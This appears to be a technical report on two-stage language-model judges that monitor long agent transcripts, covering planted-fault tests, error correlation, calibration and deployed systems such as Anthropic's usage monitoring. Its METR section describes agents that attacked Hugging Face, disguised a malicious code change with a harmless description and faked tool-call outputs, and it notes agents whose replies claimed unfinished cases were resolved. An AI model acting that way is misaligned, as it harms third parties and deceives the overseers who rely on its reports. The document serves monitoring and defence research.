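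One of the judges, a 14-billion-parameter model, was given only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault, such as paying a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible, left that reply unchanged, so the judge's input was the same with and without the fault. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the clean originals just as often. Its paired discrimination was therefore zero for all four types.

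Recall was higher for faults that could occur only in refund cases, because the judge often flagged replies in those cases even when they were clean. It flagged 13 of 17 clean replies about full-price refunds, but none of 50 clean replies in three other scenarios. When Mohammadi repeated the test on newer software for running the model, recall on the four types fell to between 20% and 26%, and discrimination stayed at zero.

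An 8-billion-parameter judge that saw every step flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99%, but its paired discrimination was slightly below zero.

The instructions matter as well as the input. When the larger model was given every step, its discrimination on the same four fault types was 0.69 if it was told to judge only the reply and 1.00 if it was told to check each step.

Even then, it often missed faults that were plainly in its input. Mohammadi added invented promises to some replies, and discrimination on these was only 0.18. One reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, though this appeared in no tool result. The judge went through all the steps and passed the run. A test of a two-stage judge therefore has to check both whether the final judge received the evidence and whether it reached the right verdict.

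### Planting a fault across windows

The same measure could test a two-stage judge on cross-window facts. An experimenter could take the clean version of the refund transcript, with refunds of $200, $180 and $110, and raise the last one to $150 so that the total exceeds the $500 limit. They would then replay the later tool calls so that the results match the change.

If the edit affects only window 4, only that window's note needs rewriting. The other three notes can stay the same in both versions, so random differences between them can't affect the result. The tester then checks whether the notes contain all three amounts and whether the final judge flags the faulty version but not the clean one.

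| All three amounts in the notes? | Flags only the faulty version? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both stages worked |
| Yes | No | The final judge misused the amounts |
| No | No | The notes lost part of the evidence |
| No | Yes | Chance, or an accidental clue in the wording |

A single pair can mislead because model output varies, so the tester needs many pairs. Suppose 100 pairs gave these invented results:

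| Notes | Pairs | Faulty versions flagged | Clean versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain all three amounts | 80 | 48 | 8 |
| Lack at least one amount | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 10 |

Recall is 50%, and paired discrimination is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Discrimination is 0.50 in the 80 pairs with complete notes and zero in the other 20. Completing the missing notes would raise the overall figure to about 0.50, if those pairs are no harder than the rest. A perfect final judge working from the existing notes could reach about 0.80, so improving the final judge would help more here than completing the notes. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on the 0.40 is roughly ±0.1.

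The final judge might also react to a last refund of $150 because it is a larger amount. The tester can check this by lowering the first refund from $200 to $150 and repeating the comparison. The totals are then $480 with the larger last refund and $440 with the smaller one, both within the limit. If the judge still flags the larger refund more often, it is responding to the amount, not to a breach of the limit. Subtracting this difference in flag rates from the original difference leaves the part due to the total.

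Moving the refunds would show how much discrimination falls when the cuts separate them. If all three are in one window, that window's judge can add them up and report the violation. If they are in different windows, the final judge has to do this from the notes. A single-pass judge should read the same pairs too, because moving the refunds apart may make them harder to connect even without any cuts.

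Refund totals would be an easy test if the note format already had a field for amounts. A harder test set should include faults that the format's designer didn't plan for, such as a promise that the agent makes to a customer early on and breaks much later. Someone other than the designer should plant those faults.

Planted faults can also be easier to find than natural ones. Mohammadi let a model run the support desk for 60 cases, and a set of rules flagged 13 of them. In all 13, the agent had stopped before finishing the task. The judge that checked each step caught 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. The runs it missed ended with replies that sounded as if the agent had resolved the case, and none of the runs with planted faults ended that way.

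## Conflicting and overconfident notes: models and experiments

A final judge can receive every fact it needs and still reach the wrong verdict if other notes contradict those facts. Notes can appear to contradict each other for three reasons.

Suppose the agent refunds $180 in window 3, but the judge of that window writes down $130. In window 4 the agent mentions "the $180 I sent earlier", and the note on that window includes the quote. The final judge has two figures for one refund and can't look at the payment itself. The conflict is visible only because the agent repeated the amount. Otherwise the final judge would include the wrong figure in its total, since no other window judge read that passage.

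Two conflicting notes may both be right about different moments. If a coding agent breaks a test in window 3 and repairs it in window 6, one note will read "the test fails" and another "the test passes". The order of the windows shows which state came last. The final judge still needs to know that the notes concern the same test, and whether the rule covers only the end result or everything along the way. The rule's scope matters because some actions, such as sending a private document, can't be undone the way deleting a file can.

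A window judge may also have lacked context. In the refund example, the judge of window 3 wrote that the agent had refunded without checking the order, because the check was in window 2. The judge of window 2 might have left out the check, but if it recorded the check and the order number, the final judge can reduce note 3 to "no check in this window". Of the three causes, this is the only one that a fact from another note can settle. No other judge read the window containing a misread payment, and when two notes describe different moments, no fact is missing.

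### One flag among twenty windows

Suppose a transcript fills 20 windows, and each window judge wrongly flags a violation in a clean window 10% of the time, independently of the other judges. A clean run then gets no flags with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so about 88% of clean runs get at least one.

Suppose also that 5% of runs contain a violation, always within a single window, and that the judge of that window catches it 80% of the time. If the final judge receives exactly one flag, Bayes' rule gives:

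```
P(one flag | clean) = 20 × 0.1 × 0.9^19                        ≈ 0.270
P(one flag | bad)   = 0.8 × 0.9^19 + 0.2 × 19 × 0.1 × 0.9^18   ≈ 0.165
P(bad | one flag)   = 0.05 × 0.165 / (0.05 × 0.165 + 0.95 × 0.270) ≈ 0.031
```

In the second line, the first term is the chance that the flag is on the bad window. The second term is the chance that the bad window's judge missed the violation and one of the other 19 raised a false alarm.

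So a single flag lowers the probability of a violation from 5% to about 3%, because a clean run gets two false flags on average and one is fewer than usual. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a single flag would instead raise the probability from 5% to about 18%.

| Flags received | Probability of a violation, 10% false alarms | Probability of a violation, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.1% |
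| 1 | 3.1% | 18.1% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 30.1% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 39.0% |

A rule that labels a run a violation if any window has a flag would catch 97% of the bad runs at the 10% rate, but it would also mislabel 88% of the clean ones. At the 1% rate, it would catch 83% of the bad runs and mislabel 18% of the clean ones.

A final judge can do better than counting flags because it reads the notes. If it could recognise nine out of ten false flags from their text and kept every true one, it would cut the effective false-flag rate from 10% to 1%. But neither the count nor the text helps much with a violation that only shows up across several windows. Window judges flag those runs no more often than clean ones, so the probability of a violation stays at 5% whatever the count.

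### Weighing yes-or-no reports

Engineers studied a similar problem for surveillance sensors in the 1980s. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best rule for a centre that receives only a yes or no from each sensor. If sensor i has hit rate h_i and false-alarm rate f_i, the rule is:

```
log-odds of a target = ln(prior odds)
                     + sum of ln(h_i / f_i)              over sensors that report "yes"
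                     + sum of ln((1 − h_i) / (1 − f_i))  over sensors that report "no"
```

For a sensor with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a "yes" adds 2.08 to the log odds and a "no" subtracts 1.50. More accurate sensors get larger weights.

These sensors all measure the same target, but each window judge reads a different part of the transcript. The rule therefore fits best when every window is relevant to the same question, such as whether the agent was rude throughout. The 20-window calculation had to average over the violation's possible locations.

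The rule also needs each sensor's hit and false-alarm rates. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* notes that these are often unknown, and estimates them by counting, treating the combined decision of the other sensors as correct. This would be risky for window judges, because if most of them made the same mistake, the one that got it right would look unreliable.

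### Copies of one model share mistakes

Chair and Varshney assumed that the sensors' errors are independent once you know whether a target is present. But window judges usually run on the same model with the same prompt, so a misread rule can cause the same error in every window.

As an extreme case, suppose one clean run in ten triggers a misreading in all 20 windows, and the other nine trigger none. Each window judge still has a 10% false-alarm rate, but only 10% of clean runs get a flag, instead of 88%. Those runs get 20 flags each, so 20 agreeing notes are no better evidence than one.

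*Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the rule to correlated errors, but the extended rule requires the correlations among every pair of sensors, every triple and so on up to the whole group. For 20 sensors, there are over a million correlations with a target present and as many without one.

Recent studies of judges use a simpler summary, based on the average correlation ρ between two judges' errors:

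```
effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)
```

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, built from five small open models, on picking the better of two responses. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so ten votes carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at about 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

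Other panels show the same pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

Using different models for different windows might help, but the evidence is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. On one of their datasets, however, Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's Gemini models did with each other. Frontier models shared few errors with small open models, yet a mixed panel of 11 got 91.5% of verdicts right by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

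These judges all read the same item, and some of their shared errors probably came from hard items. Window judges read different text, so the correlations don't apply to them directly. A tester can look for shared errors by running the window judges on clean transcripts and counting the flags in each transcript. With 20 windows and a 10% false alarm rate per window, the variance of that count should be 1.8 if the errors are independent and about 8.6 if their average correlation is 0.2.

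### How often a judge's criticism is right

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the quality of such notes. Language-model judges assessed individual steps of 225 agent runs, in simulated retail support and data-analysis coding, and wrote a critique whenever they found an error. Three experienced data scientists then labelled 1,131 of these critiques.

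| Judge | Critiques | Right place, right reason | Right place, poor reason | No error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| All | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

A critique that identifies the right step but gives a poor reason can still help a person debugging an agent, because they can open the step and see what went wrong. A final judge reads only the note, so the reason must be right too. By that standard, about half of the critiques were dependable, rather than three quarters.

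More reasoning effort cut the share of GPT-OSS's flags that were groundless from 41% to 16%. Qwen3 had an even smaller share but also found less, producing 148 fully correct critiques compared with 250 for GPT-OSS at high effort. Qwen3's accuracy also varied by subject, with 63% of its critiques fully correct for support runs but only 43% for coding runs.

The judges saw only the current step and the ones before it, while the annotators saw the whole run. This explains some of the bad flags, such as one in a coding run where a judge prematurely flagged a reasonable intermediate step. A window judge can see later steps in its own window but none of the earlier windows, so it may make more mistakes like the one about the unchecked order. The prompt also told the judges to report any error, including inefficient steps, which probably increased the number of flags.

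The 25% in the last column is a share of flags, not of clean steps, so it can't replace the 10% in the 20-window calculation. Because annotators reviewed only what the judges flagged, the data can't show how many errors the judges missed.

### What a confidence score is worth

The critiques in Counsel came without confidence scores. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that when judges do give such scores, they significantly overstate how often they are right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) treats this as an established problem.

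In theory, a confidence field can be very useful. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, found that sensors can perform about as well as a centralised test if they send a yes or no plus a few bits on the quality of their observation. But those bits have to track real quality. If a window judge gives nearly every note 5 out of 5 for confidence, the scores add almost no information.

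A designer can correct the scores by counting how often notes with each score are right, but one average can hide large differences. Suppose half of the notes with a score of 5 report events ("refunded $180") and are right 96% of the time, while the other half report absences ("never checked the order") and are right only 44% of the time. The average is 70%, which is far from the rate for either kind of claim, so the final judge needs a separate figure for each.

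*Calibrating LLM Judges* proposes linear probes instead, simple classifiers that estimate confidence from a model's internal activations. Companies that sell models through an API don't usually give access to those activations. Any correction may also fail on a new kind of transcript. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that earlier studies hadn't tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another.

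### Do models follow the evidence or the majority?

The closest experiments on contradictory notes come from question answering with search results, where documents give different answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset in which a question can have several valid answers and some documents are false or irrelevant.

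In one test, each question had two valid answers. One answer always had a single supporting document, while the other had one to three. When Llama 3.3 70B read all the documents together, its accuracy fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, because it tended to drop the answer with less support. In another test, accuracy fell by 46% as the number of documents supporting a false answer rose from one to three. A final judge with the same tendency could miss a violation described in one note because ten others read "no problem seen".

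Wang and colleagues also tried a design much like a two-stage judge. One model call reads each document and answers separately, and an aggregator combines the answers. The calls then see the aggregator's summary and can revise their answers, for up to three rounds. On FaithEval, a test with contradictory documents and one right answer, GPT-4o mini scored:

- 21.0% when it read all the documents together
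- 31.0% when it read no documents at all
- 38.5% with the separate readers and the aggregator

Reading the documents separately evidently protected the model from some of the false ones, but accuracy still fell as the number of false documents grew. On RAMDocs, separate reading beat reading everything together by only 2 to 6 points.

These tests varied the number of documents, but not their order or how confidently they were worded. Anyone with a working two-stage judge can easily test both by shuffling the notes or swapping their confidence scores and checking whether the verdict changes. Order is especially worth testing because judges that compare long outputs often favour one position.

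A final judge may also do better if it first works out why the notes differ. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected search results for 458 questions and had experts classify the disagreements. Only five involved misinformation. The rest came from outdated pages, differing opinions, or compatible answers about different things. The questions came from datasets chosen to produce conflicts, so these counts don't show how common each type is in ordinary searches. Prompting models to reason about the type of conflict substantially improved their answers.

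Short extracts made some of these disagreements look worse than they were. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events. Notes can create the same kind of false conflict if they omit what a date or amount refers to.

### Training a model to combine answers

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small model called AggLM to read eight attempts at a competition mathematics problem and write a final answer. On one set of problems from 2025, a majority vote was right 45.9% of the time. Before training, the model was given only a prompt to review and combine the attempts, and it was right 44.9% of the time. After training, it was right 50.0% of the time.

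Across four competitions, the model that was only prompted beat the majority vote in two and lost in two, while AggLM won in all four. So a model that reads everyone's reasoning doesn't always beat a majority vote. AggLM's advantage was largest when the attempts disagreed most.

AggLM did best when it was trained on all the hard problems, where the majority was wrong, and a moderate number of easy ones. It reached 46.1% on the same 2025 set with only the hard problems, and 46.7% with every available easy problem added. A final judge trained only on transcripts where a lone note was right might similarly learn to believe every lone note.

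Training AggLM, however, took about 446,000 examples built from 40,000 problems with known answers. Nobody has that many long transcripts with known verdicts, though planting faults in transcripts could produce some. Each attempt also came from a model that had seen the whole problem, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method handles notes that conflict because a judge lacked context.

### When each model holds part of the facts

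Psychologists study that situation with hidden-profile tasks. Each group member knows some common facts, which favour a wrong choice, and some facts that nobody else knows. The group can find the right choice only by pooling the unique facts. According to a meta-analysis that *Consilience* (2026) cites, human groups spend much more time on shared facts than on unique ones.

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave 65 such tasks to 15 language models. In one task, a group must choose where to evacuate. One agent is told that the river is just below the bridge, and another is told that a dam upstream is about to release water. Each fact looks minor alone, but together they rule out the bridge. Groups averaged 30.1% across the tasks, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts.

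Li and colleagues then changed how the agents communicated in 18 of the tasks:

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A "secretary" agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent states all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The models could combine the facts well once the agents had shared them. They failed when agents agreed on a choice before anyone had mentioned the facts that mattered. This supports putting effort into the notes before the final judge reads them, but reporting every fact still isn't practical, because a window can contain thousands, while each agent in the evacuation task had only one unique fact.

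The structured exchange is easier to copy. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarised the strongest evidence and what remained uncertain. Each window judge could similarly record the best evidence against its own finding. This would add one field to each note, but nobody has tested it on transcripts.

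### Anchors, quotations and warnings about missing context

Common confidence anchors add only a short scored example to each window judge's prompt, but the gain may also be small. In LLM×MapReduce, they raised scores on English question answering and summarising by about 2 points. Even with anchors, the final judge will give the notes too much weight if every window judge is overconfident by the same amount.

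Required quotations would help most when a critique points to the right passage but gives a poor reason, because the final judge could read the quoted words and find a better reason. Three 40-token quotations per window would add 2,400 tokens over 20 windows. The evidence that quotations help is indirect and comes mainly from Ou and Lapata's summaries, which improved slightly when source sentences accompanied them. Quotations also can't show that something never happened. The judge of window 3 could have quoted the $180 refund accurately and still been wrong that the agent never checked the order.

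A designer can also tell the final judge what each window judge could not see. Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2024) do this in *LongAgent*, a question-answering system where a "leader" model combines answers from "members" that each read one window. The leader's prompt states that members see separate segments and instructs the leader to pay attention to a minority that found relevant information, even if most found none. Zhao, Zu and colleagues didn't measure the effect of this instruction by itself.

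Li and colleagues tested a similar warning. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that they might have different information from one another raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, though on only three tasks. Better instructions to the manager also improved question answering in Xu and colleagues' experiments, so a few sentences of warning are worth trying.

The advice to heed a minority is sound when a judge is weighing facts such as "the agent checked the order in message 31", which only one window can contain. It can backfire for flags, because with 20 windows and a 10% false-alarm rate per window, a lone flag is slight evidence that the run is clean.

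### Going back to the windows in dispute

LongAgent's main remedy is to reread the text. Its members, based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, usually answered correctly when their window contained the answer. When it didn't, they often made up an answer instead of replying that the window didn't mention it. So when two members disagree, the leader has one of them read both windows together and answer. If the new answer matches one of the original two, the system drops the other.

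In one printed example, the question was where an author had published an article about law schools. Twenty-two members answered the *Wall Street Journal* and one answered the *Yale Law Journal*. After two merged readings, the system chose the *Yale Law Journal*, whereas a majority vote would have chosen the *Wall Street Journal*.

Rereading raised accuracy by an average of 18.9 points on texts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Newer models may invent fewer answers and so gain less from rereading. Zhao, Zu and colleagues also tried to prevent invented answers by training members on more windows without an answer. Correct refusals rose from 51.0% to 78.6%, but accuracy on questions whose answer was in the window fell from 83.3% to 78.3%.

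In the refund example, a judge that read windows 2 and 3 together would see the check and could withdraw the false accusation. But the system rereads only when it detects a conflict, and the notes agree about the refund limit, so it would still miss the $530 total. LongAgent was also weaker on questions that need two documents, where it beat GPT-4 by only 5.0 points, compared with 19.5 points on questions about a single document.

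The extra reading adds few tokens if disputes are rare. With 20 windows of 50,000 tokens, one merged reading adds 100,000 tokens to the original million, or 10%. But the two windows must fit into one call, so the designer has to keep each below half of the model's context or merge only the disputed passages. The program also has to keep the transcript available after the first stage, and the extra round of calls delays the verdict.

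More rounds don't always help. In Wang and colleagues' system, two more rounds of revision added 5.3 points on FaithEval, but every reader may have to answer again in each round. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups on the hidden-profile tasks rose to 23.3% at 15 rounds of discussion, then fell to 13.3% at 20.

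## Reports from working systems

In a working system, someone acts on the verdict and can often reopen the transcript first. The best-documented example is Anthropic's monitoring of computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets its Claude models operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the company looks for misuse of the feature.

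Most safety classifiers score one interaction (a prompt and the model's reply) at a time. This fails when each interaction is harmless by itself but many together are harmful. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with large numbers of fake clicks. The individual clicks can look the same in both cases, so a monitor has to consider many of them together.

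### From single interactions to a report on a user

In Anthropic's system, a model first summarises each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. The summary follows a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, any real-world outcome, and details such as the languages used. Anthropic keeps the exact prompt secret to make attacks on the summariser harder.

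Hundreds of these summaries fit into one call. A second model reads them, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the user's activity and possible harms. The model also cites representative interactions and assigns a harm class, using tiers and examples from its prompt. The harm class determines which reports people review. This is close to a two-stage judge, except that the first stage summarises whole interactions instead of windows, and the second covers a user's record instead of a single transcript.

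This design is well suited to detecting a click farm because the evidence repeats. If 300 summaries describe clicks on advertisements, the second model can recognise the pattern even if several summaries are poor. But the summaries have to mention the advertisements, because 300 summaries that read "clicked a button on a website as requested" could equally describe a software tester's work.

The clicks also have to end up in the same report. If a farm spread them over 50 accounts, each user's report would cover only about a fiftieth of them. Clio, a separate Anthropic system, groups similar interactions from many users and may be better suited to this case.

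The prompt tells the models to flag overtly harmful activity even if the list of known harms doesn't describe it. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. But that harm was probably visible in a single interaction, so the case doesn't show how well the second stage detects patterns nobody anticipated.

### What the quality check measured

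Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries with the original interactions, some from real users and some from testers who were trying to misuse the system. They rated each summary for accuracy (nothing invented) and completeness (every important aspect included) on a four-point scale of "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" and "No".

Sumers and colleagues report that 96% of the summaries were rated at least "Mostly" accurate and 98% at least "Mostly" complete, which they considered good enough for judging harm. The summaries came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. They don't say how many summaries were in the sample.

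These are high rates, but one usage report can draw on hundreds of summaries. Of 300 summaries, about 12 would have serious inaccuracies and about 6 would have serious gaps. An alarming summary could be one of the inaccurate ones, so a reviewer needs to read the interaction before acting on the summary.

The raters also judged completeness one interaction at a time. A rater who sees a single click can reasonably accept a summary that omits the page's address, because the address looks unimportant until it appears in 299 other interactions. The 98% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the summaries preserve a pattern that spans interactions.

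Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that usage reports are harder to evaluate. A reviewer first reads the report and, if it seems to describe a violation, opens the cited prompts and a random sample of others. The team found the reports highly reliable. They also measured the precision and recall of the harm classes against the reviewers' conclusions and used the results to improve the prompt. They published neither figure, so it is unknown how often the second stage misses harmful patterns.

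Even a published recall figure could be too high if reviewers open the prompts only when the report looks bad. Suppose 20 users run harmful schemes and the reports reveal 12 of them, which reviewers confirm. If the harm classes had flagged 9 of those 12 and none of the other 8, measured recall would be 9 out of 12, or 75%, while true recall would be 9 out of 20, or 45%.

Reading the prompts of users with harmless-looking reports would uncover some of the missing cases, but Sumers and colleagues point out that human review of unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at this scale. Anthropic could instead plant click farms on test accounts, as with the planted faults in the refund example, and count how many appear in the reports.

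### Choosing training data from coding runs

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* describes STITCH, a system that selects training data. It can tolerate more mistakes than a system that may lead to a ban, since one bad example among hundreds usually changes little. Its window judges divide each window into sub-tasks and record each sub-task's start, end, summary and score. The final judge uses these notes to assess whether the agent had a coherent strategy, completed the task and avoided going in circles.

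The short memory that STITCH carries from window to window can preserve some facts that span windows. In the refund example, a memory of "refunded $380 so far" would let the judge of window 4 detect that another $150 breaks the $500 limit. But someone has to make sure the memory includes amounts, a mistake in an early memory can affect every later note, and the windows have to run in order. The final judge doesn't receive the memories, so the $380 reaches it only if a segment summary repeats it.

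The CodeArts Model Team tested the selected data by training models on it. For three of the models, the table shows the percentage of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. "Ordinary filtering" means rejection sampling, which usually keeps the runs that succeeded.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary filtering | STITCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 42.2 | 43.0 | 48.4 |
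| MiniMax M2.5 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.4 |

GLM-4.5-Air scored 5.4 points higher after STITCH than after ordinary filtering, a difference of 27 issues. The scores are averages of three attempts, but the paper gives no error bars. On 128 Java issues, MiniMax M2.5 solved 38.3% after ordinary filtering and 43.8% after STITCH, a difference of 7 issues. The share of GLM-4.7's apps for Huawei's HarmonyOS that compiled rose from 42.8% to 61.3% after STITCH. That test has no comparison with ordinary filtering, so other training data might have helped as much.

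As with the 30-billion-parameter model, the final judge's contribution to these gains is unknown, because no experiment in the paper removes only that judge from STITCH.

The published rule for choosing segments keeps every segment whose own score passes a threshold, including good segments from runs that scored badly overall. The final judge's verdict therefore doesn't affect which segments are chosen under that rule. The team also trained on whole runs but doesn't explain in the paper whether it used the overall verdict to help select them.

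A direct test would be fairly easy because the team's software already stores the results of the automated tests that check each agent's code. The team could compare those results with the final judge's judgment of whether the agent completed the task. It could then train on equal amounts of data chosen with and without the overall verdict to see whether the second stage improves the selection.

### How Inspect Scout combines answers

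Inspect Scout is a general tool, so the second stage depends on its settings. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, built it with Meridian Labs, according to the US standards institute NIST.

Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent*, a guide to scanning multi-agent runs, lists a default method for combining each type of answer when a transcript fills several windows. The defaults use a language model only for free-text answers. The table applies some of them to the refund example, assuming that every window judge answers correctly for its own window.

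| Question about each window | Answers | Default method | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did refunds exceed $500? (yes or no) | No, no, no, no | "Yes" if any answer is yes | No |
| How much did the agent refund? (number) | 0, 200, 180, 150 | Mean | $132.50 |
| The same question, as a field in a structured answer | 0, 200, 180, 150 | Last window's answer | $150 |
| List every refund (free text) | None, $200, $180, $150 | A model reads the answers and explanations | $530, if it adds correctly |

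None of Scout's built-in formulas returns a sum. A user can write a function that does, and for a simple total this would be more dependable than asking a model to add the numbers. The mean can also hide a serious event when the answers are ratings. If one window out of 20 is rated 10 out of 10 for harm and the others are rated 1, the mean is 1.45.

An example prompt from Meridian Labs instructs a model that combines the answers to prioritise the most severe security findings and remove duplicates. This is sensible for security findings, but three refunds on one order could also look like duplicates, and merging them would lose the total. Scout reduces this risk by numbering messages continuously across windows. If the explanations cite messages 40, 62 and 85, the refunds are clearly separate payments.

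Scout doesn't combine results from different agents in the same run. If a main agent pays one refund and two sub-agents pay the others, each agent gets its own result. A person or another program then has to combine the three results.

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built on Scout that helps people examine transcripts. The tool places a model's labels on a timeline with recorded events, such as messages from a human operator and the launch of sub-agents, and links each label to its source. A person then draws conclusions from the timeline, whereas in two-stage judging a model gives a verdict from notes. Pilditch and colleagues also describe Docent, which provides language-model assistants that help people explore transcripts.

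Pilditch and colleagues describe an agent that used almost 13 million tokens on a machine-learning research project, with sub-agents using 89% of them. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, seeing up to three outputs on either side. All five labels agreed for 82% of the outputs. One model agreeing with itself doesn't show that the labels are right, and the researchers write that showing this would require labels from people.

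Opus labelled only two outputs as "Hypothesising". Pilditch and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the agent rarely formed hypotheses, because each output could have only one main label, so a smaller activity might go unrecorded. A reviewer can follow the links to check those two outputs, but would have to read outputs with other labels to find a hypothesis that Opus missed.

### When there is too much for people to read

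People may have to rely on a model's notes even with access to every transcript. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

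The researchers had six days at OpenAI and delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed nested trees of sub-agents. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigation used about $400,000 of API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, though some of that paid for analysing the agents' message board.

The researchers were therefore in a position rather like a final judge's. They spot-checked the analysis where they could, but short excerpts were hard to interpret without a lot of context, and the analysis was often hard to follow. Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data for a draft figure, and another invented differences between two datasets.

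METR also reports errors in its searches of the transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting humans returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. Another search found 96 transcripts with faked tool calls but missed others the researchers knew about.

Some accounts were misleading in tone. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had another analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first agent might have overstated the problem. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

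A final judge would have trouble with a note like that, because it can report the action correctly and still make it sound acceptable. Quoting the harmless-sounding description beside a plain statement of what the code did would make the deception easier to see. A second reading by the same model may not help much, since both readings can share a bias. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the attacking agents in this case. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out.

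The transcripts were not completely reliable either. The attacking agents had worked out how to fake the output of their tool calls, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The fakes that METR found were small and obvious tests. A program that checks quotations against the transcript would still accept a quotation from forged output, because that output is in the transcript.

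### Which mistakes a second look can catch

The systems differ in what a mistake costs and in who could notice it:

| System | Cost of a mistake | Who checks the verdict | Can they reopen the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring | A harmful user carries on, or a reviewer wastes time on a harmless one | Safeguards staff, for flagged users | Yes, through citations and random samples |
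| STITCH | A bad example enters the training data, or a good one stays out | Nobody checks each run; the trained model's scores give indirect evidence | Yes, because summaries record where segments start and end |
| Inspect Scout | Depends on the use | Whoever runs the scan | Yes, through message numbers |
| METR's investigation | The public gets a wrong account of an incident | The researchers, by spot checks | Yes, but they had time for only a small part |

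In Anthropic's system, a false alarm becomes a ban only if the reviewer makes the same mistake after seeing the evidence. A missed pattern gets no such check, because a harmless-looking report gives the reviewer no reason to open the prompts. So it makes sense for the second model to flag doubtful users, as long as reviewers have time for the extra cases.

Citations help a reviewer check the findings in a report, but they don't show what the report left out. Reading a random sample of the interactions can help with that, though it works much better for common events than for rare ones. Suppose a reviewer opens 20 of a user's 300 interactions at random. If half of the 300 are fraudulent clicks, the sample will almost certainly include several. If the harm depends on two particular interactions, the chance of opening at least one is about 13%, and the chance of opening both is about 0.4%.

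METR checked whether its set of transcripts was complete by picking 100 random messages from the agents' board and trying to find the action that produced each one. From this, the researchers estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Someone testing a two-stage judge could similarly pick random events from the transcripts and look for them in the notes. This would measure how often the notes omit ordinary events, but a sample of a few hundred might not include a single violation.
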